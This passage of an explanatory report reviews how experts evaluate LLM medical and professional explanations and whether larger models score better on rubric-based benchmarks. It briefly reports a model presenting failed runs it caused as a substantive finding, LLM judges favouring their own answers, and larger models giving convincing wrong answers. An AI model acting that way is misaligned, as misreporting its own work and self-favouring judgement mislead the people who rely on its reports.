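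The task was also unusually easy once the model had the correct abstract, because another model, GPT-4o, had written the questions and answers from those same abstracts. GPT-4o-mini only had to find the conclusion and choose a label, whereas a doctor with a question about a patient seldom has a paragraph that answers it.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, come closer to testing explanations. They turned Chinese diabetes guidelines into short statements, such as "patients with high uric acid should use diuretics with caution". Each statement had a quality score and a link to its source passage. For each question, their system retrieved up to 15 statements and five passages. Two diabetes specialists gave each answer to 100 questions a mark out of five, without knowing which system had produced it.

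The average mark for overall quality was 4.21 without retrieval, 4.68 with it, and 4.80 when the team supplied exactly the evidence each question required. Retrieval therefore produced about four-fifths of the improvement that perfect evidence brought. The test favoured retrieval because the team had written the questions from statements in the collection.

Hu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three models, using 60 questions and an automatic marker. Without retrieval, the share of answers that left out the required knowledge ranged from 16.7% for DeepSeek-V3 to 28.3% for Alibaba's Qwen-Max. With retrieval, it fell to between 6.7% and 10% for all three models. The team didn't compare small models with large ones, but we would expect the gap to narrow like this if the models had differed mainly in which facts they could recall.

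The three models converged less in how well they used the evidence. With retrieval, about 10% of Qwen-Max's answers still contradicted the guidelines, compared with 3.3% and 5% for the other two. The difference could be due to chance, since it is roughly six answers against two or three. In the main experiment of 440 questions, retrieval cut the share of claims without adequate support from 72.1% to 28.8%, so the model still made many unsupported claims even when it had relevant text.

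### What MIND left unanswered

In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026) tested MIND, a system they had built to answer patients' questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. MIND also relies on retrieval, although they describe it as a fine-tuned specialist model. They gave an open model with between 7 billion and 20 billion parameters passages from patient leaflets and drug guides, along with examples of approved answers, but left its parameters unchanged.

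An automatic marker scored MIND above both ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for doctors, on all six measures, including accuracy and safety. But ten psychiatrists who didn't know which system had written which answer preferred ChatGPT's answer to MIND's 57.6% of the time. They judged ChatGPT accurate slightly more often (78.9% against 71.6%) and found the two equally safe. MIND did better only on completeness, with 70.3% of its answers judged complete, compared with 56.3% of ChatGPT's.

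Even that advantage is doubtful, for two reasons. MIND's answers averaged 84 words and ChatGPT's 45, and longer answers tend to get higher marks. More importantly, MIND answered only 38 of the 50 questions, and the comparison left out the other 12 for every system. If each unanswered question counted as incomplete, MIND's figure would fall from 70% to about 53%, below the 56% that ChatGPT scored on the 38 questions.

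Hish and colleagues defend MIND's failure to answer some questions as a safety feature, since many of those questions concerned drug interactions, which a doctor ought to handle. A system that reports having no relevant document may well be safer than one that guesses. But MIND also failed to answer "Will escitalopram change my personality?", a question many patients would want to ask. ChatGPT could answer it from its training, while MIND depended on a small set of documents that did not cover it.

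### When documents narrow the gap

Retrieval should narrow the gap between a small and a large model when the small one lacks a fact, the hospital has a document that contains it, and the search finds that document. The small model must also read the passage correctly and apply it to the patient. The case of the 72-year-old woman meets these conditions. Every sepsis guideline lists the thresholds, and a search for "sepsis" will find them.

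Documents help less when the larger model's advantage is in reasoning. If a small model has the thresholds but miscounts the woman's abnormal signs, giving it the guideline again won't help. Documents also won't narrow the gap if both models already know the facts, or if the larger one makes better use of the same passage.

The case of the man who drank antifreeze is harder to solve this way, even if the hospital has a document about analysers that mistake glycolic acid for lactate. A simple search program looks for passages that resemble the patient's record. His confusion, fast breathing and lactate of 14 match a sepsis guideline far more closely than a technical note on ethylene glycol, so the model may receive three passages about the wrong illness. A model that identified poisoning as a possibility could search for the right document. A larger model may be more likely to do so, because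 it needs to recall only that such an error exists and can get the details from the document.

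## How do experts measure the quality of an explanation?

To learn whether a larger model explains sepsis better than a smaller one, the hospital needs clinicians to judge explanations from both. They can score each explanation, choose the better of two, or check each one against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The choice of method matters because each rewards different qualities, but none of them measures faithfulness.

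### Blinded ratings

In a blinded rating, experts mark an answer without knowing who wrote it. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study advice for people with diabetes who wear continuous glucose monitors. The study used 12 cases, each combining a real glucose trace with an invented patient. Six senior UK specialists each answered 24 questions as if writing to the patient. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and passages retrieved from guidelines answered the same 144 questions. Three specialists then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including clinical accuracy, clarity and empathy, and no specialist rated their own answers.

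The system averaged 4.37 and the specialists 3.58. Its lead was largest on empathy (1.06 points) and about half that on accuracy (0.56). Raters recorded a major safety concern in 0.7% of ratings for each.

Ratings can capture qualities that are hard to list in advance, such as tone, but experts often disagree about them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of one specialist's ratings was 0.27 for overall quality and only 0.09 for accuracy. Averaging three specialists' ratings raised these figures to 0.53 and 0.22. Reaching 0.8 would take 11 specialists for overall quality and 42 for accuracy, according to the standard formula for averaging raters. One likely reason for the low reliability on accuracy is that most answers scored about 4, which left few clear differences to agree on.

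The blinding also worked poorly. Raters correctly identified the source in 80.7% of ratings, perhaps because the system's answers averaged 211 words and the specialists' averaged 73. A rater who recognises a machine's answer may score it higher or lower for that reason. The same could happen when raters compare two models, if one has a distinctive style.

This method takes a lot of expert time. The six specialists had to give 5,184 marks for 288 answers, note safety concerns, and guess who had written each answer.

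### Choosing between two answers

Asking an expert to choose the better of two answers is quicker. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) asked four doctors to do this, and each choice typically took between 13 and 55 seconds. Two orthopaedic surgeons judged spine cases, and two family doctors judged obesity cases. They compared the team's own 8-billion-parameter model, CLR-voyance-8B, with three others.

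The surgeons preferred the small model to GPT-5 in 85.6% of comparisons, but the family doctors preferred it in only 48.0%. Their comments suggest why. One surgeon liked long lists of possible diagnoses and treatments, because missing something could amount to negligence. One of the family doctors wanted the answer first and thought it unwise to order every possible test.

A preference therefore depends on what the rater values, which the choice alone doesn't reveal. If the hospital's doctors preferred the larger model's explanations, the hospital wouldn't know whether those explanations were more accurate, more thorough or just better laid out. Even the two family doctors, who share a specialty, gave the same verdict (first answer, second answer or tie) only 47.4% of the time.

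### Marking against a rubric

A rubric splits a broad judgement into many narrow criteria, each worth points. Harmful statements can carry negative points. Nagar and colleagues divide the points an answer earns by the total positive points available, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.

For the 72-year-old woman, a rubric might give 5 points for noting that her lactate is above the threshold, 5 for citing two signs of body-wide inflammation and 3 for recommending blood cultures, and deduct 8 for advising staff to wait. An explanation that met only the first two criteria would score 10/13, or 0.77. If it also advised waiting, it would score 2/13, or 0.15.

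The four doctors agreed much better on single criteria than on preferences. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.70 when the doctors marked criteria, but only 0.03 for the surgeons' preferences and 0.05 for the family doctors'. (The surgeons' figure is misleadingly low. They gave the same verdict 78% of the time, but both nearly always chose the same model, so kappa attributes most of their agreement to chance.)

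Writing the criteria takes the most work. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 14 clinicians produced and checked 6,411 criteria for 1,536 questions. They linked every criterion that contains a medical claim to a passage in a guideline, textbook or similar source. HealthBench, PRBench and ProfBench, which cover health and several other professions, also use rubrics written by experts.

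A good answer can also lose points for omitting something the prompt didn't request. Some criteria in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark required the model to name a supporting source, although it had been prompted only to interpret the case. The ten models they tested averaged 17% of the points for finding and citing the relevant evidence, but 37% for applying it to the patient.

### T-FIX step by step

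T-FIX, the test that supplied the clinicians' nine considerations for sepsis, needs much less expert time. Specialists approve one list of criteria for a whole task, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, then marks any number of explanations against it. Havaldar and colleagues describe the procedure in six steps:

1. A language model searches the literature and drafts the criteria. Specialists correct the list until they agree on it.
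2. GPT-5-mini splits the explanation into claims, each stating a single fact.
3. It filters out claims that the patient's record doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction. About 23% of claims fail this check.
4. For each criterion, it groups together all the claims that relate to it. A claim can belong to several groups.
5. It gives each group 1 if the claims fully meet the criterion, 0.5 if they partly meet it and 0 if they don't. Each claim then takes the score of its best group.
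6. The final score is the average over all the claims from step 2. Claims that were filtered out or fit no group count as 0.

Suppose a model wrote this about the 72-year-old: "She is 72, above the threshold of 65. Her temperature is 38.6°C and her heart rate is 118. Her lactate is raised. She looks frightened. She is at high risk of sepsis." A person marking the explanation by hand would count six claims.

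| Claim | Reason for the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She is 72, above the threshold of 65 | Fully meets the age criterion | 1 |
| Her temperature is 38.6°C | With the heart rate, gives the two abnormal signs required | 1 |
| Her heart rate is 118 | With the temperature, gives the two abnormal signs required | 1 |
| Her lactate is raised | Gives neither the value nor the threshold | 0.5 |
| She looks frightened | Filtered out, because the record doesn't mention it | 0 |
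| She is at high risk of sepsis | Filtered out, because it only repeats the prediction | 0 |

The total is 3.5, so the score is 3.5/6, or 0.58. Grouping the two signs matters because either alone would only partly meet the criterion for body-wide inflammation. Havaldar and colleagues originally scored claims one at a time, and added grouping after specialists pointed out this problem.

Cutting the last two sentences would raise the score to 3.5/4, or 0.88. Cutting everything except the first sentence would raise it to a perfect 1, but the explanation would leave out the fever, heart rate and lactate. T-FIX measures how much of an explanation matches what experts look for, but not whether it is complete, so the hospital would need to check that separately.

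### T-FIX scores on seven tasks

T-FIX has 100 examples of each of seven tasks. The two in cosmology are estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter, and classifying exploding stars and other objects from their changing brightness. The two in psychology are rating politeness in four languages and naming the emotion in an online comment. The three in medicine are identifying where it is safe to cut during gallbladder surgery, predicting cardiac arrest from a heart trace, and predicting sepsis from the first two hours of an emergency department record. The scores below are for models that were asked only to give an answer and explain it in a few sentences.

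| Task | GPT-5.2-Pro | GPT-5-mini | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of matter | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Exploding stars | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Politeness | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Emotion | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
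| Cardiac arrest | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Sepsis | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

No model did best throughout, and scores were lowest in medicine. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper of the two Gemini models, had the best score on sepsis. Asking the models to reason step by step or question their own reasoning generally didn't help.

T-FIX was validated on a fairly small sample. Six people checked GPT-5-mini's work on 35 explanations, with two checking each one. They judged it 94% accurate at splitting explanations into claims, 87% at filtering and grouping, and 92% at scoring. However, the checkers were the paper's own authors, doctoral students in machine learning whom the specialists had trained. They agreed with each other least on sepsis, with a kappa of 0.35. The specialists also reviewed 10 to 20 claims for each task and mostly agreed with the scores.

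Havaldar and colleagues' gallbladder results suggest that the choice of marking model matters, although they conclude that it makes little difference. GPT-5.2-Pro ranked last of the six models when GPT-5-mini did the marking, second when a small Gemini model did it, and first when a small Alibaba model did it. A test of whether larger models give better explanations would therefore need more than one marking model.

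The correlation between answering correctly and explaining the answer as an expert would was mostly weak or statistically insignificant. On sepsis, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate of the six models (65%) but had the lowest T-FIX score, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least accurate (59%) and had the highest. Those accuracies are too close to rank the models reliably, and guessing would give 50%. Even so, the result weakens the hospital's third inference, that better task scores lead to better explanations.

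### Longer answers get higher marks

Length bias is the tendency to rate longer answers higher than their content deserves. In the comparisons where doctors in Nagar and colleagues' study chose a winner, the surgeons picked the longer answer 88.9% of the time and the family doctors 64.3%.

These figures don't prove that answers won because they were longer. CLR-voyance-8B's answers averaged about 8,300 characters and GPT-5's about 3,000, so a doctor who preferred the small model for its medical content would usually also choose the longer answer. When the two family doctors agreed on a winner between these models, they chose the longer answer only 37% of the time.

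Zhao and colleagues tested length more directly. They asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same 406 clinical questions, in Chinese. Scores on their benchmark run from 0 to 1, and on average rose by 0.0000575 for each extra character. An extra 1,400 characters would therefore add about 0.08:

1,400 × 0.0000575 = 0.0805

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's typical answer grew by about that much when the model was asked for detail instead of brevity. On the questions based on real laboratory reports, the second- and third-placed models were only 0.03 apart, so changing the instruction could matter more than the difference between them. Some of the gain may be deserved, because a detailed answer can contain more correct medical information. The rate also comes from just two models, and a Chinese character carries more information than an English letter.

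Other studies found less evidence of length bias. *MedArena* (2026) collected clinicians' preferences and found that winning answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for losing ones. After the analysis controlled for other features, bold text and lists were still significant factors, but length was not. Guo and colleagues also found no significant link between word count and overall quality, even though their system wrote almost three times as much as the specialists. The effect varies between groups of experts, so researchers need to measure it in each study.

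### Can a language model do the marking?

An LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, can grade thousands of explanations cheaply, but whether its grades match an expert's depends on what it is grading.

The best results are for short answers. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians and nine language models mark answers to 3,800 medical questions as correct or incorrect. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority with a kappa of 0.694, only slightly less than an individual physician agreed with the other nine (0.709). Gemma 3 scored 0.558 with 27 billion parameters and 0.327 with 4 billion.

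The judges also had two weaknesses that don't show in the average. Four of the five models that marked their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than models from other families did. And the two best judges never declined to judge an answer, whereas physicians declined more often as questions got harder, with the typical rate rising from 2.7% to 13.7%. Explanations are much harder to mark than these answers, which only had to fill a gap in a flashcard and which the judges could check against a reference answer.

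For longer answers, agreement varies. Zhao and colleagues' automatic marker had a kappa of 0.86 with the majority of three physicians, on nearly 1,300 judgements about one model's answers. Agreement was lowest, at 0.70, on whether the model had applied the evidence properly to the patient, which is also where the physicians disagreed most with each other. With Nagar and colleagues' rubrics, the main judge's kappa was only 0.42 overall, 0.53 for accuracy criteria and 0.24 for communication criteria.

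LLM judges did worst when choosing between whole answers. When GPT-5 judged the spine cases where both surgeons had preferred CLR-voyance-8B's answer to GPT-5's, it chose its own answer every time. LLM judges can also favor longer answers, as experts do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of medical questions and up to three places better in longer conversations.

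### Convincing wrong answers

A larger model may be right more often but make mistakes that are harder to notice. In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily post-trained models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families gave more correct answers but avoided fewer questions. They gave plausible but wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer avoided. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

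Those models are now old, but newer evidence suggests that people can't rely on preferences to detect unsafe medical answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred clinical answers were longer, and that models with higher preference ratings tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. Errors were much more common on longer case descriptions, but models still seldom refused to answer or advised referring the patient. These results don't show that the mismatch between preference and safety grows with model size.

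The hospital could test for this by putting known errors in some explanations, such as a lactate of 4.1 instead of 3.1, and counting how many its doctors miss. To find out whether a larger model's own errors are harder to notice, researchers would also need to compare how often doctors accept wrong explanations from each model.

### A fair test of size

A fair test would compare two models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same text and with the same post-training. Without this control, post-training can easily outweigh the effect of size. On Nagar and colleagues' own test, further training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 75.3% to 84.9%, above GPT-5's 77.8%, without adding parameters. However, the test favoured their model, because its training had rewarded it for meeting the same kind of rubric.

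The test should control for length, either by setting a word limit or by comparing only explanations of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) shows that length can greatly affect the results. LLM judges preferred a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter model to the original on 75.3% of all questions, but on only 59.5% of those where the two answers were of similar length. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figure fell only from 89.1% to 85.8%. The smaller model's result is less certain because at most 50 questions had answers of similar length. A strict word limit could hide a real advantage if the larger model's longer explanations contain more useful information, so researchers should report results with and without a limit.

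The experts shouldn't know which model wrote which explanation. Researchers can remove differences in layout and put the explanations in random order, then check whether the blinding worked by asking the experts to guess the source. At least three experts should mark each explanation, preferably against a rubric they agreed on before seeing any explanations. If an LLM judge does some of the marking, it should come from a different model family than the models being tested, and the experts should check a sample of its marks.

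Finally, the test needs enough questions. If experts' true rate of preferring the larger model's explanations is 60%, researchers would need about 200 questions, with one verdict on each, for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the true rate were 55%, they would need nearly 800.

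## Do larger models do better on specialist tasks marked to expert standards?

When experts set the marking criteria, the larger models in a family score higher, usually by a modest amount. It is harder to establish how much of the gain comes from size. The most detailed results come from *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a test that the chip company Nvidia built from 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. None of the tasks is medical, but they require roughly what our hospital wants, which is a specialist's conclusion with the reasons for it.

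### How ProfBench works

Thirty-eight specialists from eight countries wrote the tasks. About 45% had a PhD and 18% an MBA, and the rest had related degrees and work experience. Each spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, without help from language models, and set the kind of work they might give a junior colleague. In one finance task, the model has to write an investment memo on how an international fund raises money for vaccines on the capital markets and whether the same approach could fund other causes. It also has to explain its reasoning to the reader.

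For each task, the specialist also wrote between 15 and 60 criteria, worth one to four points each. For example, the memo earns points for mentioning that the fund could damage its credit rating by breaching its own liquidity policy. About 63% of the criteria concern reasoning, 34% concern finding or recalling information, and only 3% concern style.

The specialists then marked reports by three of the strongest models of July 2025: OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1. They marked each report yes or no on every criterion, giving 7,347 marks. Two other specialists in the same field re-marked 1,127 of these, and agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Doctors agreed far less in the studies that asked them for overall ratings or preferences.

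All the other models' scores come from an LLM judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and cover 40 of the 80 tasks. For the three models that specialists had also marked, the judge's totals differed from the specialists' by 0.7 to 1.3 points. That check didn't include any reports by small models, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

### Scores for writing reports

GPT-5 had the highest score, 65.9%. The models received the relevant documents with each task and wrote 16 reports for each task. The scores below are averages. All three model families are closed, so "smallest" and "largest" refer to product tiers.

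| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, full) | 50.1% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 (nano, mini, full) | 39.3% | 53.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 with reasoning (Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro) | 49.4% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

In each family the second step up brought a smaller gain than the first. Wang and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns to size, but we can't tell that from the scores alone, because nobody outside the companies knows how much the tiers differ in size. If GPT-5-mini were ten times larger than nano, and GPT-5 three and a half times larger than mini, the gains of 10.2 and 5.6 points would be consistent with every doubling in size adding the same amount.

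The flattening also differs between fields. In physics, GPT-5 did no better than mini (49.3% against 50.8%). In finance, it scored 12.1 points higher than mini, a larger gain than mini's 7.0 points over nano. The case for buying the largest model therefore depends on the field, and results from one field may not apply to another.

Four comparisons involve open-weight models, whose sizes we know. The last column shows each gain divided by the logarithm of the size ratio, which puts the pairs on a common scale.

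| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 20 billion: 48.4% | 120 billion: 54.9% | 6.5 | 8 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 30 billion: 44.6% | 235 billion: 54.0% | 9.4 | 11 |
| Qwen3, version without reasoning | 30 billion: 49.3% | 235 billion: 54.2% | 4.9 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 109 billion: 35.4% | 400 billion: 39.4% | 4.0 | 7 |

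All eight are mixture-of-experts models, and the table gives their total parameters. The two Llama models both use 17 billion parameters per token, so comparing them suggests that more total parameters can help even when the number used per token stays the same.

If the hospital's two vendors were selling a small and a large model from one such family, the hospital might expect the larger one to score 5 to 11 points higher on this kind of test. That range is a rough guide based on four pairs of models. Each pair compares only two sizes, so the results can't show whether the gains level off.

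Report length doesn't explain why GPT-5 scored higher than the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Its reports averaged about 5,500 characters, compared with 9,000 for mini and 9,800 for nano. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write about a third more than usual, its score rose by only 1.1 points.

The ProfBench scores also fit the earlier finding that size matters more for recall than for reasoning, although here the models had documents to work from. The results include 11 comparisons between a model and the next size up in the same family, counting a separate pair of Gemini models without reasoning. In nine of them, the larger model gained more on the criteria for finding or recalling information than on those for reasoning. The gap between the two gains was small, often one to three points. For example, GPT-5 scored 7.7 points higher than GPT-5 mini on finding or recalling information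 and 6.1 points higher on reasoning.

### Size says little across families

The advantage of size nearly disappears when we compare models from different families. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without reasoning scored ten points higher than the larger Llama 4 model, which has 13 times as many parameters and came out almost four months earlier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, beat the same Qwen3 model by only two points.

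Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models without reasoning: these three, the larger Qwen3, the smaller Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Across the six, the correlation between score and the logarithm of total parameters is only 0.26, so size accounts for about 7% of the variation, compared with 91% in Li's test of factual recall. Six models are too few to give a precise figure, but a hospital comparing two unrelated models shouldn't expect the larger one to do better.

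Other changes can raise scores as much as using a larger model. GPT-5 scored 61.1% with minimal reasoning and 65.9% with long reasoning, a gain of 4.8 points, which is almost as much as the step from mini to the full model. Removing documents had a larger effect, lowering o3's score by 9.4 points and that of o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, by 11.9. The gap between the two was 5.7 points without documents and 3.2 with them, so retrieval seems to help the smaller model slightly more here too.

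### Models as markers

ProfBench also tests how well models mark reports, and these results are easy to confuse with the results for writing them. The marking model receives a report and one criterion, and must decide whether the report meets it. Its score is macro-F1, which measures how closely its verdicts match the specialists', minus a penalty for bias. The penalty is the gap in generosity between its marking of the model it treated most generously and the model it treated most harshly.

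The gains on this score flatten after GPT-4.1-mini, which beat nano by 20.8 points, while the full GPT-4.1 beat mini by only 0.5. Of the 20.8 points, 8.5 came from closer agreement with the specialists and 12.3 from a smaller penalty. Nano marked o3's reports 14.5 points too low and Grok 4's only 0.7 points too low, while mini treated the three models almost equally. Agreement with the specialists fell by 0.1 points from mini to the full model.

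Llama 3.1 scored only 0.9 points higher with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion, whereas Llama 3.3, a newer model with 70 billion, scored 3.4 points higher than Llama 3.1 of the same size. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that better post-training can matter more than size. However, most of the newer model's advantage is in fairness. Without the penalty, the 405-billion-parameter model agreed with the specialists slightly more often than Llama 3.3 did (77.0% against 76.7%).

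The Llama models are useful because Meta has published their sizes, so we can see the shape of the curve.

| Llama model | Agreement with specialists (macro-F1) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 45.7% |
| 3 billion | 66.2% |
| 8 billion | 73.2% |
| 70 billion | 75.4% |
| 405 billion | 77.0% |

Agreement rises steeply up to 8 billion parameters and then by only about two points for each tenfold increase. This is the clearest levelling-off in ProfBench, but marking a report is a much easier task than writing one. To check whether a memo mentions the liquidity policy, a model doesn't need to know that the policy matters, because the criterion already includes that knowledge. A small model may therefore be good enough to mark sepsis explanations against a clinicians' rubric without being good enough to write them.

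### HealthBench and PRBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the large rubric test closest to the hospital's problem. An LLM judge marks responses to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by 262 physicians. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 67.2% on HealthBench, similar to its ProfBench score.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, did better on HealthBench than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model the previous summer, at one twenty-fifth of the price. The price suggests that nano is much smaller, though OpenAI has disclosed neither model's size. The Densing Law predicts gains like this. But a comparison across generations can't measure the effect of size, since within the GPT-4.1 family, nano scored 17.5 points below the full model on ProfBench's reports.

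*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test for law and finance. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, had 182 professionals write its 1,100 tasks and 19,356 marking criteria. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They based the tasks on their own work and on what clients ask them. The tasks cover 114 countries and territories, which matters in law because a correct answer in one jurisdiction can be wrong in another.

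Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model can lose points, for example, for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Independent experts reviewed the rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. LLM judges then marked the answers. On 101 tasks, two of the three candidate judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.60, against 0.59 between experts).

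The best of 20 models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of the tasks, the best scores were 0.39 and 0.37. These scores are lower partly because Akyürek and colleagues defined the harder half as the tasks on which these same models had done worst.

Newer models consistently did better than older ones, but size had no such clear effect. In finance, gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, and as Kimi K2 Thinking, which has roughly eight times as many total parameters. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote much shorter answers than the other three, which busy readers might well prefer even if brevity earned no credit under the rubric.

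Models often reached a correct legal or financial conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning, a failure that would matter to anyone who relies on their explanations. A test that marked only the conclusions would have counted those answers as successes.

### GDPval and professional work

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with professionals from 44 occupations on tasks such as writing a legal brief, preparing slides or forecasting sales. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes how expert graders saw a model's work and a professional's without knowing which was which, and rated one as better than, as good as or worse than the other. When the test came out in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in nearly all sectors.

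We can't learn much about the effect of size from those results. The leading models are closed, so anyone who plots their GDPval scores against parameter counts has to estimate the counts. If size does affect the scores, errors in those estimates would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs its own version of GDPval in which a language model compares the work. If scores on that version didn't rise with model size, the reason could be how the language model judges, and professionals might still see a difference. A weak relationship would still be plausible, because size had little to do with ProfBench scores across model families. Office work depends on following instructions, using tools and checking the result, and developers can improve all of these in post-training.

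### Two studies of explanations

Marks for reports and briefs cover more than the explanations in them. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) assessed explanations on their own. They rated up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, as high quality, compared with 80% to 86% of those from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the prompt.

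Each model read another model's output, decided, for instance, whether it was harmful, revealed personal information or was factually correct according to a reference answer, and then had to justify its verdict. The small model's justifications sometimes didn't match the verdict or were too general to explain it. These were not specialist explanations. An explanation of sepsis can have the same faults, but it also needs medical knowledge that these tasks didn't test.

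Biskupski and Kleber audited a subset of the explanations themselves. They had chosen Qwen2.5 7B as a baseline to confirm that smaller models explain much less well, so they began the audit expecting it to do worse. QwQ also differs from Qwen2.5 7B in more than size, because Alibaba trained it to reason at length. The 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 had both passed the earlier rounds of the study, and auditing their explanations alongside those of the 7-billion version would have shown the effect of size much more clearly.

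They conclude that models with at least 32 billion parameters can generally produce usable explanations. They base that threshold on one model of exactly that size and another of unknown size. They also report that better explanations went with more accurate verdicts, whereas the T-FIX results showed mostly weak links between the two. The difference may come from the tasks. A model that misunderstands what counts as a successful attack on a chatbot will get both the verdict and the explanation wrong, but a model can classify a sepsis patient correctly for reasons no clinician would give.

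For their master's thesis, *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, Andersson and Wang (2026) asked three closed models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) for 240 short explanations of computer code and of how to classify software requirements. They set narrow word limits, which reduced the effect of length. In a survey and an LLM judge's ratings of selected pairs, no model was consistently better on every quality, and the survey respondents and the judge sometimes disagreed. The three models also had similar scores on ProfBench (53.5% to 56.8%), so we wouldn't expect a large difference between their explanations.

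### The best models of late 2026

The models in most of these tests are more than a year old. Epoch AI has tested newer ones on its employees' work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Its staff mark the results by the standards they apply to each other's work, and a score of 100% means the organisation could hand the task over to the model. In the October round, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

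In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. This is close to GPT-5's scores on ProfBench and HealthBench, but the tasks and criteria are too different for the comparison to measure progress since GPT-5. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. The average also excludes a simple charting task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

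In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong explanation of its own results. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then reported those missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. This explanation would have seemed plausible to a reader who saw only the write-up. The models being evaluated did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgement.

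In November, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee. Neither round of testing can separate the effect of size from that of training, but the results rule out one explanation for small gains, that the best models have no room left to improve on professional work.

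### What the comparisons hold constant

In ProfBench's report-writing results, scores rose in all 11 steps from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. That would be very unlikely if neither size nor anything that comes with it made a difference, but it is hard to tell what else changes with size.

Seven of the 11 steps are between product tiers whose sizes the companies haven't disclosed. The tiers may also differ in training data and post-training. In addition, a company would have little reason to sell a larger model at a higher price if it found the model no better than the small one. Product families will therefore tend to show a benefit from size even if some attempts to scale up fail.

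The other four steps involve known sizes, but we can't assume equal training for any of them, so none of the comparisons clearly changed only the parameter count. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 model on about 40 trillion tokens and the larger one on about 22 trillion, so that pair may understate the effect of size. Alibaba trained the original 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model partly by distillation from larger models, so its post-training differed from that of the 235-billion-parameter model.

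None of these studies fits a scaling law to expert ratings. ProfBench's specialists marked reports by only three models, all among the best available, and only one of which, DeepSeek R1, has a published size. All of the benchmark's findings about model size therefore depend on the LLM judge.

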